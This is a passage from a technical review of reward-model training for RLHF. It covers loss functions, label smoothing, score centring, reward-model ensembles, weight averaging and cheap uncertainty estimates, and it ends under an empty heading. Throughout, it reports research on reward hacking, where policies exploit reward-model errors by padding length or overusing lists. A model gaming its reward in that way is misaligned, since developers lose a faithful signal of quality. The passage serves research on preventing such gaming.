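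The regular loss ignored m, and the margin loss subtracted it from the gap as Llama 2's had. The third, which they introduced and called scaled Bradley–Terry, multiplied the loss by m:

loss = −m log σ(r_c − r_r).

A "much better" pair therefore counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs with the same gap. The researchers started from Llama 3.1's 70-billion-parameter chat model and trained a reward model with each loss. They repeated the experiment starting from a model that had already been trained to predict helpfulness ratings and scored 93.0 on RewardBench by itself.

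| Loss | RewardBench, from the chat model | RewardBench, from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue that the margin loss penalizes correct predictions too heavily. When annotators rate an answer as much better and the reward model already scores it one point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss only 0.94. But the slope of the loss, rather than its value, determines how strongly an update pushes the two scores apart. The next table gives both for pairs with m = 3.

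| Current gap | Regular loss (slope) | Margin loss (slope) | Scaled loss (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right order) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1 (right order) | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −3 (wrong order) | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

At a gap of 1, the margin and scaled losses push about equally hard, but they differ on the other two rows. The margin barely increases the push on a badly misranked pair, because the slope was already near its maximum of 1, but it increases the push tenfold on a pair three points apart in the right order. Scaling triples the push everywhere, so it adds the most on badly misranked pairs. It also leaves the best gap unchanged when annotators agree on the rating, so in the earlier example, where nine in ten annotators preferred the same response, the gap would still be 2.2.

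Annotators probably also make fewer mistakes on clear pairs, which the scaled loss weights most heavily. Even so, the 1.2-point advantage on RewardBench may be partly luck, because the researchers tested several checkpoints for each loss and reported the one with the highest score.

A later comparison is less favourable to scaling. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from three smaller language models on two datasets with similar ratings. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six combinations of model and dataset on RewardBench, but the margin loss won in four of the six on RM-Bench, another public test.

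Neither study trained policies against reward models that differed only in these losses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used an improved version of their scaled reward model for their main reinforcement learning runs. For one further PPO run, they used a different reward model, which predicts ratings. They also trained policies with regular, margin and scaled versions of DPO, which scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on ArenaHard, with margins of error of nearly three points. DPO fits no separate reward model, so even a difference between these scores would have been only indirect evidence about the reward model's loss.

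### Learning the margins from the ratings

The margin and scaled losses both depend on numbers the developer picks by hand, and nothing guarantees that "much better" should count for exactly three times as much as "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn a set of thresholds that divide the possible score gaps into ranges, one for each rating. The probability of a rating is

P(rating) = σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap),

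and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual rating. Suppose "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5 and "better" covers gaps from 1.5 to 3. At a gap of 1, the predicted chance of "slightly better" is 24 per cent, of "better" 26 per cent and of "much better" 12 per cent. The remaining 38 per cent covers ties and a preference for the other answer.

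The best version, in which the thresholds were symmetrical around zero, had the highest average in seven of the 12 combinations of language model, dataset and test. In one direct comparison with the ordinary loss, it reduced RewardBench errors from 433 to 282 and the average gap on those errors from 3.8 to 0.5. The researchers present the smaller gap as a large gain in reliability, but a reward model whose scores are smaller overall will also make smaller errors, so the raw gaps are hard to compare. The researchers also trained every model for eight epochs, which may have hurt the ordinary loss's results.

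Afsharrad and colleagues' test of shifted labels matters more for retraining. They moved between a quarter and all of the labels by one level on the rating scale, and the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent on the original labels. Learned thresholds might therefore help a developer whose newer annotators use the scale differently from earlier ones. The researchers did not train any policies with these reward models.

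### Softening or correcting doubtful labels

If a label is wrong, the Bradley–Terry loss still pushes the scores towards it. Label smoothing limits the damage by treating every label as slightly uncertain:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(r_c − r_r) − ε log σ(r_r − r_c).

With ε at 0.1, the loss for a pair is lowest at a gap of 2.2, so a single comparison can no longer push a score towards infinity. A developer can also set ε from the annotator's rating. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this with probabilities such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest, which correspond to ideal gaps of 2.9 and 0.6. Unlike a margin, this method penalises gaps that are too large as well as those that are too small. On RewardBench, it was the best of six losses in one combination of model and dataset and the worst in two.

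Smoothing treats good and bad labels alike unless the developer can tell which ones are doubtful. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) identifies doubtful labels by averaging the gap between the two responses' scores across several reward models. If the average gap clearly contradicts a label, the developer can reverse the label, and if the gap is close to zero, the developer can smooth it. The average gap can also serve as an adaptive margin, which gives pairs with larger gaps a larger margin without any human rating. However, reward models trained on the same labels can share a mistake, and their average gap can then support the wrong label. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) likewise sets margins from the reward model's confidence, as a cheaper alternative to human ratings, and reports benefits for reward accuracy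 and on downstream tasks.

Zhu and colleagues' method, iterative data smoothing, needs only one reward model. After each epoch, it replaces each label y with a mixture of the old label and the model's own prediction:

new y = (1 − β)y + βσ(r_a − r_b),

where y starts at 1 if the annotator preferred answer a to answer b and at 0 otherwise. Suppose y is 1, the model predicts a 60 per cent preference for a, and β is 0.7, the value used in the experiments with language models. The new label is 0.72. For frequent kinds of comparison, the model learns the true preference before the labels change much. For rare ones, the labels drift towards 0.5 before the model has learned from them, so it never becomes confident.

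This requires stopping training at the right time. In Zhu and colleagues' equations, training settles only where every label is 0.5 and every gap is zero, so training for too long would erase the common preferences too. In practice, they went back to the best checkpoint on validation data at the end of each epoch.

The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs, then trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. With the ordinary loss, the reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while with iterative smoothing their held-out loss kept falling. The researchers then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint from each method. Under the ordinary loss, the policy showed overoptimisation within a few thousand steps, whereas under iterative smoothing its true reward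 kept rising. This is direct evidence that changing the loss can delay overoptimisation, but the policy was very small and the simulated labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### Controlling the level and size of scores

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't keep the scores near any particular value. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave the answers in RewardBench scores between −33.5 and 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected one in its pair. A penalty during training can correct the level, even where it varies from prompt to prompt:

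centring penalty = λ(r_c + r_r)².

With λ at 0.01, scores of −20 and −22 get a penalty of 17.6, while scores of 1 and −1 get none, although the gap is 2 in both cases. The penalty depends only on the sum of the two scores, so in principle it can correct their level without affecting which is higher.

A penalty of λ(r_c² + r_r²) limits the spread of the scores as well as their average level. Once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so without the penalty the scores can grow indefinitely. With λ at 0.01, the loss for a pair that always gets the same label is lowest when the two scores are about 3.4 apart, instead of infinitely far apart. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that their learned thresholds also tend to grow, and they prevent this with a penalty on the squared thresholds.

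How much the level matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained their strongest policy with a version of REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, that samples four answers per prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. Any offset common to all four cancels out. With PPO, the value function has to learn the offset. The level matters most when a developer applies a fixed cut-off, as Meta did with Llama 2's safety scores.

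Labels for individual answers can also set the level of the reward model's scores. Touvron and colleagues added a term to the safety model's loss that trained it to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. On held-out data, the share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent. Pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent, so it did not reflect most of the improvement.

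A reward model can also be trained without pairs, by predicting each answer's rating with squared error as the loss. Nvidia trained its helpfulness model this way, and the model's scores typically stayed within the 0-to-4 range of the ratings. On RewardBench, it was about as accurate (93.0) as the scaled Bradley–Terry model trained from the same chat model (92.7). The researchers then trained it further on pairs and exaggerated the resulting change in its weights to improve accuracy, which produced the reward model with scores as low as −33.5.

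### Shared layers and non-negative factors

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) tries to preserve what the underlying language model has learned. The reward model's new output layer starts with random weights, so training it can distort the layers beneath. The method keeps the original text-generating output layer beside the new one, with both using the same lower layers, and adds a second loss that the model can reduce only by remaining good at generating text. One version of this second loss is

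−log σ(β log(π(y_c|x) / π(y_r|x))),

where π(y_c|x) and π(y_r|x) are the probabilities that the text-generating layer gives to the preferred and rejected answers. This is the DPO loss without its reference model, which the method leaves out to save memory. Another version uses the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change how the model computes the reward. An ordinary reward model multiplies the entries of the hidden state by weights that can be positive or negative. Theirs adds up factors that can't be negative:

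r(x,y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in the answer, and each Φ is that factor's importance across all answers. The model learns a probability distribution for every θ and Φ instead of a single value. The total loss is the expected Bradley–Terry loss plus η times a KL penalty, which keeps these distributions close to ones that favour values near zero. A factor therefore keeps a large weight only if it substantially improves predictions.

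For example, suppose there are factors for accuracy, clarity and length, with importances of 2, 1 and 0. A short answer with strengths of 1.5, 1 and 0.2 scores 4, and a longer, less accurate answer with strengths of 1, 1 and 3 scores 3. The actual factors have no labels, so the researchers had to use GPT-5 to interpret them.

Duan and colleagues compared several losses by training two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a mixed collection of preferences. The table gives accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on RewardBench.

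| Loss | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 68.8% | 64.5% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
| With a margin | 69.6% | 66.1% | 74.7% | 72.9% |
| With label smoothing | 68.5% | 61.1% | 74.7% | 76.6% |
| With a fine-tuning loss on the shared layers | 71.5% | 66.8% | 75.8% | 77.3% |
| Non-negative factors | 74.2% | 72.5% | 77.2% | 79.7% |

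The margin and label smoothing made little difference on held-out pairs, and on RewardBench each helped one model and hurt the other. The text-generation loss helped both models on both tests, but the non-negative reward model scored highest in all four cases. When Gemma 2 2B was trained on ten times as many pairs, the text-generation loss scored 78.9 per cent on held-out pairs, against 78.8 for the non-negative reward model.

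The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the ordinary Gemma 2B reward model and 0.12 for the non-negative one, on pairs whose rejected answers were deliberately longer and better formatted. Policies exploit this kind of bias during reinforcement learning. In a best-of-n test with a gold reward model, Duan and colleagues found that the ordinary reward model led to overoptimisation as the KL divergence grew, while the non-negative model's scores stayed in line with the gold scores.

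Their PPO results are weaker than reported. They trained two 8-billion-parameter policies against a larger non-negative reward model and report that average scores on eight standard tests rose by 12.15 and 6.57 points. But the starting averages they give don't match the individual test scores. Recalculated from those scores, the averages rose from 67.5 to 75.0 for the first policy and from 62.1 to 62.3 for the second. Most of the first policy's gain came from two tests, one on trivia and one on reading comprehension. For the second policy, four of the five competing methods produced a higher average.

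Duan and colleagues also had two experts compare the first policy's answers to 50 prompts with those of the model it started from, without knowing which model wrote which answer. On average, the experts preferred the trained policy 51 per cent of the time and the original model 31 per cent, but the test did not include a policy trained against an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

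## Combining several reward models, from 2023

Even with a better loss, a policy trained against a single reward model can exploit that model's errors. From 2023, several groups trained a handful of reward models on the same preference pairs and combined their scores, hoping that if one model overrated an answer, the others would not. The models in such an ensemble all predict the same preference, whereas Llama 2's two reward models measured different qualities, helpfulness and safety. Once the ensemble's scores are on a common scale, a wide spread means that at least one model is wrong.

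### Why the models disagree

Preference pairs determine how a reward model scores answers like those in the pairs, but not how it scores other answers. In the earlier example, where longer answers were a little better within the labelled range of 50 to 200 words, one reward model might learn to reward the number of points an answer covers, and another the number of words. Both would rank the labelled answers about equally well, but only the second would give a high score to a 1,000-word answer that repeats itself. Since the data don't favour either model, which one training produces depends on random factors, such as the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training pairs.

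In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this with T5, a Google language model. They pretrained five copies from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size.

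On Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen summaries much lower than the model that had picked them did. The models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, especially with a weak KL penalty.

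### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores r₁ to r_k into one reward:

- mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- minimum: R = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k
- variance penalty: R = mean − λ × variance

Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
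|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 4, −1 |
| Mean | 2 | 2.67 |
| Minimum | 2 | −1 |
| Variance | 0 | 6.89 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2 | −0.78 |

B scores higher under the mean, while A scores higher under the minimum and the variance penalty. A is the better choice if the third model's low score for B reflects a real fault rather than an error by the model. The variance penalty also lowers the reward when one model's score is unusually high. Scores of 2, 2 and 8 have a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, so with λ at 0.5 the reward is 0, lower than any of the three scores.

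Taking the minimum works only if the models' scores are centred. If the third model's scores were all 10 points lower, they would always be the lowest, and the other two models would have no effect. B would still have the higher mean score, by the same margin. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added the centring penalty to their models' loss.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

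R = −τ log(average of e^(−r/τ) over the models).

A large τ gives the mean and a very small τ gives the minimum. Answer B's reward is 2.31 when τ is 10, 0.09 when τ is 1, and −0.89 when τ is 0.1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ).

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to the KL coefficient β by default, though they note that the two control different things. They ran no experiments, and when β is 0.01 their default gives a λ of 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 in PPO runs with the same β. A variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71 per cent, so a λ as large as 50 would add a lot of noise to the reward.

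### The first test against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and a 1.4-billion-parameter model as the policy. The policy generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled one as better. In one version of the data, they reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then trained ensembles of five proxy reward models that differed only in random seed. Most experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters.

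Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three combinations ended with a gold score about 30 per cent above the average for a single proxy on clean labels, and up to about 75 per cent above it on noisy ones. A percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale's zero is set, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

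Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which considerably lowered the policy's final gold score.

The researchers also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained against the mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. The policy trained against the mean was therefore moving towards answers that some of the reward models overrated. An ensemble of four did nearly as well as one of five, but an ensemble of three did noticeably worse. The gains also held for proxy reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy.

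The label noise in this experiment was fairly easy to deal with. Randomly reversed labels don't favour any particular kind of answer, whereas human annotators can share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Different pretraining and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and found smaller benefits. They compared pretraining ensembles, whose five members came from different pretraining runs, with fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. On Reddit summaries, they used 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of several outputs, and a larger reward model to compare the picks with the SFT model's summaries. The win rate was 85.3 per cent for an average single model, 87.3 per cent for the mean of the fine-tuning ensemble and 90 per cent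 for the mean of the pretraining ensemble.

By the larger reward model's scores, reinforcement learning led to overoptimisation most often with single reward models, in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, and least often with pretraining ensembles. But the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, showed more overoptimisation.

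Which reward models were in the ensemble mattered more than how their scores were combined. Taking the mean usually performed best or close to it, and taking the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives. Coste and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for cautious combinations, perhaps because their noisy labels led each model to make more errors that the others didn't share.

Some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble. After training on the helpfulness data, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the source. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against single members changed in similar ways, so averaging could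 not have prevented this. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are good at capturing uncertainty about close decisions but can be confidently wrong far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how much shared error limits an ensemble. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² with average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

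σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, this variance is 0.6σ², the same as for 1.67 models with independent errors. Ten models are equivalent to 1.82 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2. In best-of-n sampling, Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how far the winner's score overstates its quality is proportional to the square root of this variance. Five such models lower the bound by 23 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if their errors were independent.

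An ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its reward models share. If every model adds two points to any answer with a list, the scores for those answers all rise equally and the variance between models stays the same. Finding the error takes outside evidence, such as people's comparisons of answers with and without lists, so an ensemble can't replace fresh labels.

### Averaging the weights

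An ensemble has to run every member on every answer. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores. The reward models all start from the same SFT model, or from checkpoints saved during one SFT run. Each is fine-tuned with a different data order and slightly different settings, such as the learning rate. Averaging each weight across the models then produces one reward model of the usual size.

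Averaging would fail for networks trained from scratch, because two networks can learn the same skill in different internal units, and averaging them unit by unit would mix unrelated functions. It works for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model because they stay similar enough. Ramé and colleagues tested pairs of reward models on 92,000 comparisons of unfamiliar summaries. The averaged model was at least as accurate as the two originals were on average, and about as accurate as a combination of their scores. All the accuracies were within about a percentage point of each other.

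Weight averaging may also reduce the effect of mistaken labels. Using a simplified mathematical model, Ramé and colleagues show that if a fine-tuning run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight of p, while averaging their weights gives it p². With weight averaging, a feature that 90% of runs learn gets a weight of 0.81, and one that 20% of runs learn gets 0.04. Features that help a model memorise a wrong label tend to vary between runs, so averaging the weights suppresses them. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels, the weight-averaged model fit the reversed labels less closely than the ensemble did and was slightly more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

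They then used reinforcement learning to train policies to summarise Reddit posts. The policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with one trained against the best single model. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimisation further but did not raise peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate. The same language model supplied the preference labels and judged these comparisons, so the test could not detect errors in its preferences. The researchers had the resources to run an ordinary ensemble of only two models, which did worse than a weight average of two, and they did not compare the methods with more models.

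Weight averaging gives no measure of disagreement among the models, and it can't combine models from different pretraining runs, which formed the most useful ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. It also keeps any bias that every run learns. Ramé and colleagues give the example of a preference for long summaries. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a policy whose better answers also carried an irrelevant bias, and found that weight averaging did not stop reinforcement learning from amplifying it.

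### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Some methods measure uncertainty without training and running several full reward models. The most efficient ensemble in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) is one language model with several scalar heads, each of which adds very few weights. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three heads led to gold scores similar to those from three separate models. But the heads share all the other layers, so if those layers represent a padded answer and a complete one in the same way, no head can score them differently.

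Another option is to share one frozen model and give each member its own LoRA matrices. This saves memory, but the matrices change the calculation inside the model, so the model still has to process each answer once per member.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. They take the hidden state e from its last layer and estimate how unlike the training answers a new answer is:

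uncertainty = b × √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = cI + the sum of eeᵀ over the training answers.

Here b and c are constants and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the hidden state had only two entries and M were a diagonal matrix with values of 100 and 4, because the training answers had mostly varied in the first entry. With b at 1, a hidden state of (1, 0) would have an uncertainty of 0.1, (0, 1) would have 0.5, and (0, 4) would have 2. With 4,096 entries, the calculation takes about 17 million multiplications per answer, while running a second 7-billion-parameter reward model takes about 14 billion operations per token. The theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, so the formula's usefulness in practice has to be tested by experiment.

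Zhang and colleagues' full method, AdvPO, looks for the output weights, within a plausible range, that are least favourable to the policy's answers as a whole compared with a set of reference answers, and trains the policy against those weights. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. They used GPT-4 together with human labellers to compare the resulting policies. The table gives AdvPO's win and loss percentages, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

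| AdvPO compared with | Anthropic conversations, wins–losses | Reddit summaries, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| PPO with the same reference answers | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
| Three 3B reward models, variance penalty | 43–30.5 | 77–20 |
| Five LoRA reward models, variance penalty | 65.5–19 | 84–16 |

When PPO also used the reference answers, AdvPO's lead on summaries fell from 57 points to 16, so much of its advantage came from those answers. The full-model ensemble was also at a disadvantage because its three members had 3 billion parameters each, to keep their total size close to that of AdvPO's single 7-billion-parameter reward model. The three small models did worse than one larger model with an uncertainty estimate, but the comparison didn't include three 7-billion-parameter models.

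### Tests in 2026

Ensembles are still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). But in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found that the benefits of ensembles did not carry over reliably to newer training methods. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that makes an answer more likely if it scores above its group's average and less likely if it scores below.

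They also introduced a new method, SignCert-PO, which reduces the influence of answers that a slight change in the reward model would move to the other side of the average. For each answer, it calculates how far the output weights would have to move to do this:

Δ = |reward − group average| / distance of the answer's hidden state from the group's average hidden state.

The method then multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the strength of the correction. If an answer's reward is 0.5 above average and its hidden state is at a distance of 2, Δ is 0.5/2, or 0.25, and with ε at 0.1 the answer keeps 60 per cent of its effect. At a distance of 10, Δ is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes the answer less likely instead of more likely. The method needs neither extra reward models nor the reward model's training data.

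The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's output to a human-written reference on Reddit summaries, or to the reference response on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The ensemble had three smaller reward models, again to keep the total size similar.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
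|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Single reward model | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model in all four cases. On AlpacaFarm it did better, but only because training against the single model had made the policy worse than the SFT model. The ensemble's policies were within about a point of the SFT model, so it prevented the damage but added little improvement. The members' small size does not fully explain the poor results, because larger members didn't help on summaries with Pythia 1B, the only case where Ono and colleagues report trying them.

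The estimates based on one reward model did better. AdvPO and SignCert-PO each beat the ordinary single-model method in five of the six cases, though one of AdvPO's wins was by only 0.1 points. AdvPO made each training step about 50 per cent slower, while SignCert-PO added almost no time. SignCert-PO's advantage was largest when the reward model was trained on few preference pairs, and shrank as the number of pairs grew. It did not prevent the gold score from collapsing when the KL penalty was very weak.

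These policies are small by 2026 standards, and many of the ensemble's results come from a single run. The researchers also tuned every method using the gold model's judgements. This tuning would cost more for a developer who has only human labels.

### When several models are worth the cost

Five 7-billion-parameter reward models need about 70 gigabytes for their weights, compared with 14 for one. Using five instead of one to train a 7-billion-parameter policy raises the total computation, estimated by the earlier method, from 70 to 126 billion operations per token, an increase of 80 per cent. Each retraining also takes five times as much computation.

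With the same amount of compute for scoring, a developer could use one reward model of 35 billion parameters. Coste and colleagues argued for ensembles partly because pretraining a larger reward model takes a lot of compute, but that argument is weaker now that developers can download pretrained models in many sizes. In comparisons at similar total size, one larger model mostly did better, especially with an uncertainty estimate that takes little compute.

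A full ensemble makes most sense when the developer already uses the largest suitable reward model, has few or noisy labels, and plans to optimise hard against the reward. Members with different pretraining help more than extra copies with different seeds. If the developer has already trained several versions from one starting model while tuning settings, averaging their weights takes almost no extra compute and is worth trying first.

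Coste and colleagues left open whether an ensemble still helps when the developer regularly retrains on fresh labels. The reward models from successive rounds could form the ensemble without extra training runs. Even if using the whole ensemble as the reward takes too much compute, a developer can run it on a small sample of the policy's answers, and growing disagreement among the reward models would be a reason to collect new labels.

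## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy, 2024–2026

Researchers have mostly judged larger reward models, new losses and ensembles by pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons. This assumes that a more accurate reward model trains a better policy, which Meta claimed for Llama 2 without testing it separately. From 2024, several groups tested this assumption by training policies against reward models of different accuracy. They found that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well, but those of reinforcement learning much less reliably.

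### A test with ten reward models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model then served as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which made 90 pairings.

They also optimised the chat model against each of the ten, using best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. For each pairing, they divided the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the gold model.

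The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Proxies of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. In the PPO runs, the policy trained with the most accurate proxy did about as well, on average, as one that always ranked second.

This set-up probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. The ten reward models shared a starting model and differed mainly in label noise, whereas reward models from different developers differ in many other ways.

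Accuracy would be a sufficient guide if the proxies' errors were independent noise, as in the earlier example with normally distributed scores. Let s be the standard deviation of the true reward divided by that of the noise. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(s)/π, and the real share of any gain in score = s²/(s² + 1).

If their errors were independent noise, reward models with accuracies of 67, 75 and 83 per cent would turn 25, 50 and 75 per cent of a gain in score, respectively, into real improvement. Wen and colleagues found clear exceptions to this relationship in their best-of-n results. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell under strong optimisation, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, even when accuracy was similar. Independent noise can't cause such a fall, so some of the proxies' errors must have favoured particular kinds of answer.

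### Which prompts and answers to test on

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy also depends on the test set. Wen and colleagues first measured accuracy on the answers in RewardBench, which come from many models, and then replaced them with answers from the policy's starting model. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-n sampling, from 0.75 to 0.64. They did not test accuracy on answers from the trained policies.

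The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The most predictive pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-n sampling, but a very good answer and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to rank answers of higher quality. Bai and colleagues had found reward models less accurate when both answers scored highly, so average accuracy can hide a weakness on the answers that matter most for PPO.

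With best-of-n sampling, the reward model's accuracy predicted results better when the test prompts matched the task. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with maths results, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt had a correlation of at most 0.34. With PPO, the correlation for maths accuracy was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the policy answers others. But PPO results were still sensitive to the choice of prompts, and the correlation weakened as GPT-4o rewrote more of the test prompts.

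Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* to test how well reward models judge whether an answer suits a particular user. Each test item pairs an answer that meets the user's criteria with one that is good in general but ignores them. The best reward model reached at most 76 per cent accuracy in any subject area. Ma and colleagues report that this test predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks do. But they judged the policies by the same kind of personal criteria, which explains some of the agreement.

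### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three T5 models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness.

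The reward models had trained for different numbers of steps. Their accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 per cent for relevance, 64 to 77 per cent for factuality and 44 to 70 per cent for completeness. On all three tasks, a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy.

Three other reward models, with accuracies of 70, 78 and 71 per cent, judged the policies. They were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, and a policy could score well with them by exploiting their errors. The researchers also picked the best policy from many runs. Only one reward model per task can be the most accurate, while many are moderately accurate, so a moderately accurate one would usually produce the best policy even if accuracy made no difference.

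Training also stopped when the policy's KL divergence passed a threshold, so some policies may have trained for longer than others. The experiment therefore isn't good evidence that high accuracy makes policies worse, especially for larger models or general chat. It does suggest that other properties of a reward model matter. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, but for factuality its rewards varied less.

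### Why close scores slow training

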